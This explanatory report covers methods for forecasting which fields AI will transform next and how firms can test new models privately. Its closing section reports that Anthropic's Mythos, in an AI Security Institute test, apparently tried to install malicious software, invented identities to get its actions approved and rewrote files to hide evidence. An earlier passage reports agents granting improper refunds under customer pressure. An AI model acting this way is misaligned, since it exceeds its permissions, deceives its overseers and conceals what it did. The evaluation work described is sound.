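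In one example from the study, two models correctly answered a physics question, one briefly and the other with a derivation. The judge preferred the derivation both times and overlooked a mistake in it. The derivation came from the more capable model, but a weak model trained to write out derivations might get the same verdict.

The worst failure came with the reasoning models of early 2025. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the reasoning models' mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. In the simple logistic model, a task with a predicted success rate of 10% would actually have a rate of 48% to 69%. The average squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models and 0.24 for the three ordinary models released in the same half-year. Hiding the written reasoning from the judge roughly halved the error, but it was still far too high.

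A forecaster would most have wanted a warning about that jump. The method apparently measures progress well when new models solve problems in a familiar style, but it can't estimate ability from a new style until some models with that style have known scores. It does worse with older references for the same reason. In science, the error for models from early 2026 was 0.25 with references from the previous half-year and 10.39 with references from 2023.

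Pairwise judging worked in coding on six commercial models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with all reasoning hidden. That matters because developers usually don't publish their best models' reasoning. The judging cost $55 to $105 for each half-year of models, which most organisations could afford.

### Can solutions in one field predict ability in another?

The study's appendix includes a test that comes closer to the question of which field will change next. The researchers took the judge's verdicts on solutions from one field and used them to predict the same models' ability in another. The table gives the squared errors:

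| Ability predicted | Baseline | From its own solutions | From mathematics | From science | From coding or cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 | 2.52 | 1.59 | 0.35 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 | 1.16 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 | – | – | 0.08 to 0.31 |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 | – | – | 0.08 to 0.31 |

Solutions in coding and cybersecurity predicted ability in each other's field and in science and mathematics about as well as solutions from those fields did. But solutions in mathematics and science did not predict ability in coding or cybersecurity significantly better than the baseline, and predictions of coding from mathematics were slightly worse than assuming no progress.

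A model's performance on long tasks with tools seems to be some guide to its general ability, but its exam answers are much less useful for predicting whether it can do long tasks. This is consistent with the gap in law between performance on exams and on client files. A bank that wants an early sign of progress would probably learn more from how models handle long programming jobs than from how they answer questions for financial analysts, even though finance is closer to its own work.

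Extending the result to law or finance is an extrapolation, because the study didn't include either field. The same 16 models also appear in every comparison, so an unusual group of models could have produced the whole pattern. The fields may predict each other only because long transcripts show more clearly a general ability that matters in all four, so the result doesn't establish that training in one field improves another.

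The test also used information that a forecaster in a new field would lack. To turn verdicts about coding into a forecast for science, the researchers had to know how well the reference models did on hard science tasks. Fine-tuning also needs examples from the field, and observational scaling laws need weaker models' scores on the task itself. An insurer could get this data by writing its own tests and running older models on them. If a field has no tests at all, a forecaster has to start from what its tasks require.

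## Can the next fields be named from descriptions of the work?

Descriptions of the work can help a forecaster judge which tasks suit AI, but there is little evidence that they help predict which field will advance next. Researchers have tried rating what each task demands, rating how much of each job AI could speed up, and asking people to predict when AI advances will happen. How well each method has worked matters because an insurer with no tests of its own could use any of them now.

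### Rating a task on 18 scales

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposed ADeLe, a method that describes tasks and AI models in the same units. *Nature* published a revised version under the same title (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026). ADeLe needs only the text of a task, whereas observational scaling laws need weaker models' scores on it.

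GPT-4o rates each task from 0 to "5 or above" on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and picking out relevant information. Five cover knowledge, with levels running roughly from elementary school to graduate school. The other two measure how unusual the task is and how long it would take a competent person. A separate score from 0 to 100 measures how hard the answer is to guess.

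The instructions for each scale describe every level and give three examples. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10^(level − 1) could do a task at a given level, so level 3 means one in 100 and level 5 means one in 10,000. Five of the researchers also rated samples of the tasks, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with their consensus.

A model's *ability profile* comes from its results on a collection of 16,108 questions, which cover 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks:

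1. The model answers all the questions.
2. For each level of one scale, such as knowledge of natural science, the researchers keep only questions that demand no more than that level on every other scale. This reduces the chance that a model fails a science question because of difficult logic.
3. They calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a logistic curve.
4. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time.
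5. They repeat this for the other 17 scales.

For Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, about 3,800 natural science questions remained after the second step, and the curve gave an ability of 4.3. Adding harder questions to the collection would lower the model's average score but should hardly change the ability figure.

The scales also show why a subject's name is a poor guide to difficulty. A small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. The model's quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K problem requires levels 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, while the hard olympiad problems require around 4 and sometimes 5. The 77-point gap within mathematics was far larger than the gaps between professions in the MIT FutureTech survey.

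### How well do the ratings predict success?

Comparing a model's profile with a task's demands gives a rough forecast. For more accurate predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a program that averages the votes of many decision trees. It uses a model's past successes and failures to learn which combinations of demands tend to make that model fail. Each AI model needs its own predictor, so someone has to run the model on the collection first.

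The predictions were scored with AUROC. This is the chance that, given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, both picked at random, the predictor gave the first a higher probability of success. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. An AUROC of 0.75 means that the predictor ranks 75% of such pairs correctly, not that 75% of its predictions were right.

| Questions to predict | 15 models, from demand ratings | 15 models, from a fine-tuned language model | GPT-4o, from demand ratings | o1, from demand ratings |
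|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The fine-tuned language model in the third column predicted success directly from the question text. It did as well as the demand ratings on familiar tasks but worse on new tasks, the kind a forecaster must predict in an unmeasured field.

The results were weaker for reasoning models. On new benchmarks, the demand ratings scored 0.71 for OpenAI's o1 and the fine-tuned model scored 0.70, so the ratings had lost most of their advantage. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions. Today's models are much stronger than o1, the best in the study, so the collection is probably even less useful for predicting where they fail.

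To rank fields, a forecaster also needs predicted success rates that are right on average. On new benchmarks, the typical gap between predicted and actual rates was about four percentage points. That is quite accurate, but law and finance were less than six points apart in the MIT survey, so errors of that size could put them in the wrong order.

Zhou and colleagues left out tasks that require long answers or have several valid answers, which would exclude most legal memos and investment reports. Their evidence is therefore narrower than the claim in Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) that the profile can predict performance on any task.

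### One contract on the scales

Suppose a company wants to buy a supplier, and a lawyer asks an AI model whether one of the supplier's contracts requires the customer's consent to the sale. The contract is 40 pages long, and the model must cite the clause. The ratings and abilities below are invented, but the scales are real:

| Scale | Task demands | Model's ability | Reason for the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
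| Attention and scanning | 4 | 3.6 | One clause matters, and it relies on definitions elsewhere |
| Identifying relevant information | 4 | 4.8 | Several clauses look relevant but aren't |
| Verbal comprehension | 3 | 5.2 | The wording is formal but standard |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 5.1 | An exception refers to another exception |
| Knowledge of applied sciences | 4 | 4.9 | This scale includes law |
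| Unusualness | 3 | 4.5 | The question is common, but the contract is private |
| Volume | 3 | 4.2 | A lawyer would need about an hour |
| Natural science, spatial reasoning | 0 | – | The task doesn't need them |

The model has enough ability on every scale except attention. If attention alone determines the result, and each extra level of demand lowers the log-odds of success by 2, the log-odds are 2 × (3.6 − 4) = −0.8, which is a 31% chance of success. If the lawyer splits the contract into sections and this lowers the attention demand to 3, the chance rises to 77%. The method is most useful to an organisation for finding possible ways to change a task that a model currently fails.

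If the report had to be right about ten such contracts, the chance of a perfect report would be about 7%, even with the split. Zhou and colleagues call this effect *amalgamation*. They added the volume scale partly to separate it from real increases in difficulty.

The scales would not capture several things that matter in a real acquisition. If the customer waived its right to consent in an email that the model never sees, the model could meet every demand and still give the wrong answer. The study also included few tasks in which a model has to act, see what happens and change its plan, so a good profile on single questions is weak evidence of how a model would perform on a week-long project.

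Law also shares a single scale with medicine, education, business, agriculture and most engineering. A model that knew a lot of medicine and little law could have the same ability on this scale as one with the opposite strengths. If a developer bought thousands of legal tasks for training, the model's profile might barely change. The scales could distinguish law from finance by other demands, such as quantitative reasoning, but not by the professional knowledge each field requires.

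A profile also doesn't show how a model tends to behave. In the contract example, a cautious model might report that a schedule is missing, while another might guess what it contains. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) measured four such tendencies, including risk aversion and a habit of answering when unsure. Too much or too little of a tendency can make a model fail, so they modelled the chance of success with a curve that rises and then falls, instead of the usual S-shaped curve. Abilities and tendencies together predicted success better than either did alone. The effect may be smaller in ordinary work, because they pushed models towards these tendencies and wrote easy questions that would reveal them.

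The levels are also approximate. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody had calibrated them against human populations. It uses published results from school and reasoning tests to estimate how rare each level is among people worldwide. After this adjustment, AI models stood higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities. But the estimates rely on a language model to extrapolate from the people who took the tests to the rest of the world. Calibration matters less for predicting performance on a single task, because that only requires the task and the model to be on the same scale.

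### Asking workers what their jobs demand

Few organisations have a written list of tasks that a language model could rate. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) therefore asked workers which abilities their work requires. They used responses from 410 employees in six broad areas, from warehouses to data and programming. Each employee chose five important activities and, for each one, divided 100 points among the five abilities it needed most.

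The answers were surprisingly similar. Planning, factual knowledge, working memory, language and knowing how to carry out procedures got the most weight in nearly every activity. Activities differed mostly in secondary abilities, such as understanding other people or recognising patterns. This makes it hard to rank fields from descriptions of their work, because fields with similar descriptions will get similar scores.

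A model could score similarly for law and finance. Prunty and colleagues score a model's suitability as a weighted average of its abilities on a logarithmic scale. Across the six AI systems they tested, the averages were 5.59 for factual knowledge, 4.02 for language and 1.99 for planning. As an invented example, suppose lawyers give these abilities weights of 30%, 40% and 30%, and analysts give them 35%, 40% and 25%. The scores are then 3.88 for law and 4.06 for finance, a difference of only 0.18. Gemini 3.1 Pro's planning ability was almost 1.9 higher than that of the next best system, so progress by one model could easily matter more than the difference between the two fields.

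Prunty and colleagues describe their scores as a way to choose tasks for a pilot, not as probabilities of success. They tested the method on 20 simulated AI systems whose abilities they had set themselves, and it ranked pairs of systems correctly by suitability 90% of the time. But the simulation used the same assumptions as the method, so it can't show that the scores predict performance on real work.

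### Which jobs looked exposed in 2023?

Exposure scores begin with a list of the tasks in each job. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou and colleagues (2023) asked people and GPT-4 whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality of the work. In their main measure, a task counts fully if the model alone would be enough, and half if someone would first have to build software around the model. A job with 20 tasks, of which 4 need only the model, 10 need extra software and 6 meet neither condition, would score (4 + 10 × ½)/20, or 45%.

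On a broader measure, which gives full weight to tasks that need extra software, the human raters scored mathematicians, tax preparers and quantitative financial analysts at 100%. Jobs that depend on writing or programming tended to score high, while those that depend on scientific skills and critical thinking tended to score low. Judging by these ratings, AI would affect writing, programming and calculation before most scientific work.

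The mathematicians' score of 100% measured exposure rather than capability. Raters thought a model with suitable software could save mathematicians a lot of time, but GPT-4, the best model at the time, could not do research mathematics. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was solving nearly all the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The high score looks sensible in hindsight, but tax preparers had the same score, and it didn't indicate when models would become good at mathematics.

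Other economists used similar task descriptions to estimate exposure. *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (Briggs and Kodnani, Goldman Sachs, 2023) gives one set of estimates, which can be roughly compared with later evidence on usage and performance.

The performance figures come from the MIT survey. The usage figures come from Anthropic's Economic Index, which matches conversations with Claude to tasks in O*NET, the database the survey also uses. In the index's first report, from February 2025, computer and mathematical tasks accounted for 37% of conversations.

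| Measure | Science | Law | Finance and business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure: share of work AI could automate, Briggs and Kodnani, 2023 | 36% | 44% | 35% |
| Adoption: share of Claude conversations, Anthropic, early 2025 | About 6% | About 1% | About 6% |
| Capability: successful answers in the MIT survey, models up to August 2025 | 54.8% | 49.8% | 55.6% |

Law comes first in exposure and last in both usage and performance. The exposure estimates could still have the order right, because they count how much of a job AI might do, while the MIT figures measure how well it did on tasks that researchers had already judged suitable. Law could have more suitable tasks than finance and still have a lower success rate on them. The gaps in the last row are also small.

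The usage row depends on whether you adjust for the number of people working in each field. Scientists make up less than 1% of US workers, and their share of conversations was about seven times their share of employment. For legal and financial work, the two shares were roughly equal. Students may account for some of the scientific conversations. The figures also cover only Claude, which is especially popular with programmers.

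Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI*, combined Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 ratings with Claude usage to calculate "observed exposure". They found that 97% of the usage was on tasks rated as having at least some exposure. So the ratings were good at ruling out tasks that people wouldn't use a language model for, but much worse at showing how far usage had spread. In computer and mathematical jobs, the ratings put 94% of tasks within reach of AI, but Claude usage covered only 33%.

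Usage data alone can't show how much of that gap comes from the models' limits and how much from slow adoption. Prunty and colleagues object to using either usage data or ratings for planning, because usage data show only how people already use today's systems, and ratings depend on guesses about models that people don't understand well.

*The Delegation Divide* (2026), by Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, presents a newer index that is meant to separate what AI can do from what stops people from using it. They registered their hypotheses and method in October 2026, before starting the main ratings. Several AI models estimate how much of each task an agent could take over and what share of the working time it would save. The models also mark whether the task requires physical work, an accountable person, personal trust or access that an agent lacks. A law firm could use these marks to tell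 a task that AI can't do from one that a lawyer must sign off on. But the ratings assume a particular level of technology, so they can't show when a better model will change them.

### Dates from AI researchers

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts helped to survey 352 AI researchers about when AI would be able to do particular tasks. Grace and colleagues reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Unlike exposure scores, these answers give dates, so it is possible to check both their order and their timing:

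| Task | Median forecast in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Robots could fold laundry in 2025, but more slowly than people |
| Write simple Python programs | About 2024 | OpenAI's Codex did this in 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | About 2026 | Models could do this by about 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper in November 2025 |

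The researchers ordered the three written tasks correctly but put laundry first when it should have come last. They therefore got three of the six possible pairs right, which is what you'd expect from guessing. These four tasks are a small selection with fairly clear outcomes, so the full list might give a better or worse result. The Putnam comparison also favours AI, because the model used a lot of computing.

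The researchers predicted the order of these milestones better than the time between them. They expected about 24 years between a good school essay and a top Putnam score, and the actual gap was about two. A university that relied on the forecast would have correctly expected AI to write essays before it solved competition mathematics, but if it had also planned around the dates, it would have had far too little time to change how it taught and examined mathematics.

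AI Impacts repeated the survey several times. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for when AI would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. A 13-year shift in one year suggests that researchers were reacting to progress more than anticipating it.

Other forecasters have made the same kind of mistake. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records on other questions) how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave it an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Models from OpenAI and Google reached that standard in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating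 progress.

This evidence is about speed and doesn't show that experts put fields in the wrong order. If their predicted dates were all too late by the same amount, the order would still be correct. But the 2016 answers put laundry too early and the Putnam competition 25 years too late, so shifting every date by the same amount wouldn't fix them.

### Can AI models make the forecast?

AI models have read more than experts, so an organisation might hope they would forecast better. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how well six models forecast scientific advances in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They turned 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into 17,429 questions. The questions cover whether a method will achieve a certain result by a certain date, which approach will work, how to design a solution, and when the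 result will appear.

The models answered between 45% and 53% of yes-or-no questions correctly when asked whether an advance would happen by a given date after their training data ended. Always answering "no" would have scored 57%. Accuracy was close to chance in every science, from 46.4% in materials science to 51.6% in medicine. GPT-5.4 was better at predicting how a problem would be solved than whether it would be solved by the deadline, and chose the right technical approach from four options 79% of the time.

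The yes-or-no questions are harder than a forecast about a whole field. In one pair, GPT-5.4 had to judge two similar claims about how a new type of drug would affect opioid painkillers in mice. Only one claim came true, and the model got both wrong. Someone could correctly expect rapid progress in pain research and still have no idea which claim to choose. Near-chance accuracy on such questions therefore doesn't show that AI models would be equally bad at ranking law, finance and science.

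All six models also tended to predict dates that were too late. The median error was 6.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 26 months for GPT-4o. The choice of events probably exaggerates this bias, because the collection includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. Even a good forecaster who expected some of them to take years would look too pessimistic.

One question avoids that problem because nobody knew the answer when the models made their forecasts. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6%, and Wu and colleagues asked when a model would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached it in May, earlier than any of the forecasting models had predicted. It's only one question, but the models' mistake is in the same direction as the human experts' mistakes about AI.

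With the same background information, people correctly answered 73% of yes-or-no questions about 100 advances in AI research, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this doesn't show that people would beat current models. Wu and colleagues recruited the participants after many of the advances had happened. They told them to skip anything they recognised, but some participants may have remembered more than they realised.

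### Which approach has faced a test of order?

The AI Impacts survey has come closest to a real test, because it ranked tasks before anyone knew the outcome. It ranked the three written tasks well relative to each other, but poorly relative to the physical one. None of the four tasks in the table is professional legal or financial work, so the survey's record is little help in predicting which of those fields will come next.

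Exposure scores also imply an order, but their creators didn't design them to predict when each field would advance, so the comparison with the MIT survey is at best an accidental test. It doesn't support the forecast that law would come first, but it can't decisively refute it either.

The tests of ADeLe are more rigorous, but they measure only how well its ratings predict whether a model will succeed at a particular task when that model has already answered thousands of other questions. Ranking fields by when they will advance also requires a forecast of how models' ability profiles will change, which the ratings don't provide. A forecaster could assume that each ability will keep rising at its recent pace, but a new training method could make that assumption wrong, as reasoning models did with the assumptions behind other prediction methods.

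Researchers could set up a fair test quite easily. They could rate a sample of tasks from many fields now, publish the order in which they expect models to reach 50% success in each field, and check it against new models over the next two years. Three fields would not be enough, because a random guess would put science, law and finance in the right order one time in six. With six fields, a random guess would be right one time in 720.

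## How can an organisation detect a new capability in its own field?

An organisation can detect a new capability by running each major new model on a private set of its own tasks and comparing the results with the previous model's. About 50 tasks are enough to show a large gain, such as a rise in success from 20% to 40%, though not every time. A law firm or a bank could proceed like this:

1. Draw a random sample of 50 to 100 finished pieces of work, including some that AI now fails.
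2. Record how long each piece took a person and what a mistake in it would cost.
3. Keep the tasks and reference answers private.
4. Write a rubric for each task that gives partial credit.
5. Test every major release with good tools and enough computing time, and rerun the previous model alongside it.
6. Have experts mark the work without knowing who or what produced it.
7. Read the logs, which are full records of what each model received, did and produced.
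8. Replace some of the tasks regularly.

### Choosing the tasks

A random sample of tasks works better than staff suggestions, because people tend to remember unusual cases. The sample needs to include tasks that AI still fails, since a model that already passes 90% of the sample has little room to improve.

However, testing only on tasks that a model has failed can create a false breakthrough. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of success on every task, and a bank keeps 50 tasks that the model failed on its only attempt. The recorded score on those tasks is 0%, but the same model will pass about ten of them, or 20%, if the bank runs it again. To avoid mistaking this for an improvement, the bank should discard the results it used to pick the tasks and run the old model again for a starting score.

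The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) shows the value of hard tasks. The institute has private sets of over 280 open-ended questions each in biology and chemistry. People with doctorates or similar experience scored only 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models overtook the biologists in 2024, but the questions were hard enough that the institute could still use them to measure progress after that.

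The time a task takes a person can help an organisation set an AI agent's computing budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that in software and cybersecurity, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on a one-hour task and billions on a one-week task. If a bank gave every task the same small budget, the agent would run out mostly on the long ones.

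How serious errors are matters because a pass rate counts all failures the same. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. An agent that gave up would get the same score of zero.

Keeping the test set private protects it from contamination. Allens (2025), an Australian law firm that tests models every year, warns that commentary and sample answers from its 2024 report may have reached the models it tested in 2025. It found no word-for-word copying, but subtler influence would be hard to spot. Testing a commercial model also means sending the tasks to its developer, so a firm needs a contract that bars the developer from training on them.

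### Marking the work

Partial credit can reveal progress before a model completes a single task, as in the earlier example of a task with 20 steps. Suppose a firm has 50 tasks, and a new model meets 80% of the requirements while the old one met 70%. If each model's share typically varies by 15 points from task to task, the standard error of the difference is 3 points, so the 10-point improvement is very unlikely to be luck.

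The firm still needs the strict score to decide whether it can rely on the work. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can produce a complete research answer from primary legal sources, uses all-or-nothing grading to measure reliability. Artificial Analysis offers a compromise for Harvey's legal tasks by reporting how often a model misses no requirements, at most one, or at most two. A law firm could treat a rise in near-passes as an early sign of a new capability and a rise in full passes as evidence that the model is becoming dependable.

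The wording of a rubric's requirements matters too. Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells legal AI tools, points out that an answer can identify the right legal doctrine but misapply it, or cite a real authority that doesn't support the point. A rubric should therefore require that the cited authority support the argument.

A firm also has to check that its rubric measures something useful. The AI Security Institute scored laboratory instructions from 1 to 10, where a score below 5 meant an essential component was missing. It then tried some of the instructions in a real laboratory to validate the scores. A law firm could compare its rubric scores with partners' decisions on whether they would send the work to a client.

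Blind marking, which GDPval and the MIT survey both used, stops an expert's opinion of AI from affecting the score. Including some human work makes the blinding more convincing and provides a baseline.

### Giving the model enough time and the right tools

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much a small computing budget hides. They tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with much larger budgets than usual:

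| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems. But newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so an organisation that tests with a small fixed budget can miss the progress it is looking for. Nobody can tell in advance whether credit analysis behaves more like mathematics or like the medical questions, but a bank can find out by doubling the budget on a few tasks and checking whether the score still rises.

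*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) suggests a check that can be done without any new runs, by working out which finished runs would still have succeeded with a smaller budget. If halving the budget would have changed almost nothing, the original budget is probably large enough.

These gains may be larger than a law firm would see. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of the model's submissions was correct, and in half of the runs they told the model whether each submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. On HealthBench, models sometimes reached a good answer and then made it worse. A law firm has no answer key for new work, so it should mark only the final version.

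*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) points out that a success rate describes the model and its setup together. A firm should therefore test a new model twice if it can, once in the old model's setup to measure progress and once in the best available setup.

This need not be very expensive. Grupen and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7, the best model in their May 2026 test, cost about $51 per legal task. At that price, running 50 tasks would cost about $2,500. Expert marking could easily cost more. If each answer took half an hour to mark, comparing two models on those tasks would take 50 hours of marking.

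An organisation should count refusals separately from failures. Suppose a bank gives a model 50 tasks about financial crime, and the model passes 12, fails 28 and refuses 10 on safety grounds. Its success rate is 24% on all the tasks and 30% on those it attempted. The first figure shows what the bank can use today, and the second is a better guide to the model's ability, though the refused tasks may have been harder.

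### How large must a rise be?

Suppose a model passes a share *p₁* of *n* tasks and its successor passes *p₂*. A standard test divides the rise by its standard error:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

At the usual 5% level, a difference counts as real if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For a rise from 20% to 40%, the results are:

| Number of tasks | Standard error | z | Chance of detecting a true rise of this size |
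|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.6 points | 1.6 | 35% |
| 50 | 8.9 points | 2.2 | 61% |
| 80 | 7.1 points | 2.8 | 81% |

So 25 tasks are too few, and 50 are just enough. The figures in the last column are lower than many people would expect because luck can make the observed rise smaller than the true one. Even with 50 tasks, a firm would miss a real improvement of this size about four times in ten.

Marking errors make detection harder still. If experts misjudge one answer in ten at random, true rates of 20% and 40% will appear as 26% and 42% on average. The measured rise shrinks from 20 points to 16, and z falls to 1.7 even with 50 tasks. Having a second expert mark the doubtful cases may therefore be as valuable as adding tasks.

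Running both models on the same tasks helps because the firm can ignore tasks that both pass or both fail. Suppose the old model passes 10 of 50 tasks, and the new one passes 9 of those plus 11 others. The models differ on 12 tasks, and the new one passes 11 of them. If the models were equally good, each would have an equal chance of being the one that passed each of those 12 tasks, and a split at least this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. If the new model passes every task the old one did, six extra successes are enough to meet the 5% significance threshold, so 50 tasks can reveal a rise as small as 12 percentage points. With 25 tasks, a rise from 20% to 40% means five extra successes, which is just short of that threshold even if the new model fails nothing the old one passed.

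Repeating each task makes a score less uncertain, but adding tasks helps more. The AI Security Institute usually runs every task ten times, but it calculates the standard error from the number of tasks, not the number of attempts. Suppose a model always passes 10 of a firm's 50 tasks and always fails the rest. The standard error of its 20% score is 5.7 points however often the firm repeats the tasks. If the firm treated ten repeats as 500 separate tasks, it would get 1.8 points and take small differences far too seriously.

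Testing several fields also produces false alarms. If a bank tests ten independent fields at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The same is true if it tests one field at ten releases. The bank could raise the threshold for z to about 2.8, or it could repeat any surprising result on a fresh set of tasks. Requiring two positive results in the same field cuts the chance of a false alarm across ten fields to about 2.5%. Both methods would miss more real gains.

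### What do the logs add?

A statistically solid score can still be wrong if the tasks are faulty. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 models on the airline part of τ-Bench, a test in which an AI customer service agent looks up and changes bookings while following the company's policy. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the reference answer contradicted the policy. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had database or grading errors.

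Removing the faulty tasks raised the share of tasks that agents completed on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0% on average. That increase is about the size of the smallest gain that a test of 50 tasks can detect.

The exact size of the correction depends on whether the researchers judged the tasks fairly. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing such tasks raises the average score even if they are sound. But they also gave AI judges the logs and reference answers without the original grades, then checked each suspect task by hand. A law firm could use the same method to look for mistakes in its own answer key.

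Logs can also reveal differences between models with similar scores. In 13 of the remaining tasks, a simulated customer pressed the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, both older models, had roughly equal success rates on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. A bank would want to know how often a model gives in to such pressure before letting it answer customers.

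Kirgis and colleagues also cite other studies in which tool-use errors accounted for over half of failures on some tests. If a model failed because it couldn't open a spreadsheet, the bank should fix the software and run the test again. Logs can also reveal successes that don't count, such as when an agent finds the answer online.

They recommend deciding what the analysis is for, making sure the logs are complete, checking AI-written labels against human ones, and comparing how often a behaviour occurs in successes and failures. This last step can suggest better ways to use a model. In Harvey's legal tests, agents that checked a draft and then revised it completed 1.5 percentage points more tasks on average, a large difference when the best model completed only 7.1%. This may be because better agents revise more, so a firm would need to test whether telling its own agent to check and revise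 its drafts helps.

### Keeping the set useful

Even private tests can become saturated. Vals AI retired *CaseLaw v2*, its private set of questions about Canadian court cases, for this reason, although the best model, Grok 4.3, had reached only 79.31%. A firm should therefore add harder tasks before scores reach 100%. Logs from old tests can still help, because the way models solve easy tasks gives some information about their ability.

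If a firm replaced every task at once, it could no longer compare new models' scores with those of earlier models. It could instead replace ten of its 50 tasks each year and run the previous model on the new tasks as well. If the new tasks are harder, both models will score lower on them. The firm could also keep a downloaded open model as a fixed reference, in case a developer withdraws an old commercial model.

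### What do law firms and governments do?

Law firms have run simpler versions of this procedure. Linklaters asks models 50 hard questions from ten practice areas and gives each answer up to five marks for substance, three for citations and two for clarity (Duncan, *Linklaters gives AI exam on English law*). The best score rose from 4.4 out of 10 in 2023 to 6.4 in 2025 (Irish Legal News, *Linklaters tests AI with legal exams to assess reliability*). According to Above the Law (2025), large firms often run such tests, but Linklaters does so publicly.

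Allens uses a similar marking scheme for Australian law, with 30 questions and three attempts at each. Twenty-three senior lawyers marked the answers in 2025. Two models, GPT-4o and OpenAI o1, gave high-quality answers to six questions. By the formula above, a later model would need 13 to be clearly better. The test has only about three questions per practice area, so it can't reliably show which areas of law models are improving in, although the average marks give more information than the count of good answers.

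The Allens test measures legal advice from a single prompt, so it could miss a model that had become good at reviewing long documents. The test was also slow. Before the firm finished its assessment, developers had released Gemini 2.5, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. AI markers could speed this up, provided the firm first checks them against its own lawyers, as *Legal Research Bench* did.

The AI Security Institute does the same kind of monitoring on a much larger scale. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 frontier systems in fields that include cybersecurity, chemistry, biology and software. Success on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025. The institute says that these trends shouldn't be treated as a forecast, and that it may underestimate the models because it doesn't always use as much computing power or custom software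 as it could. Its report concentrates on security risks, so a bank can copy the method but can't use the scores to judge lending work.

Outside evaluators can also test models before release. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* (August 2026) explains that the institute removes many of the public versions' restrictions, which helps it tell whether a model can't do a task or is refusing to. Most companies don't have this access, but some can still get an early warning. In cybersecurity, the institute found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A bank that uses only open models to keep its data confidential could therefore test closed models on invented files to see what open models may later be able to do, though the delay may be different in finance.

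### Finding capabilities that nobody thought to test

A fixed set of tasks can't reveal a capability outside it. In one of the institute's recent tests, Anthropic's Mythos reportedly tried to install malicious software, invented identities to get its actions approved and rewrote files to hide the evidence, all without specific instructions. The researchers hadn't seen such behaviour before, and found it by giving the model room to act and watching what it did.

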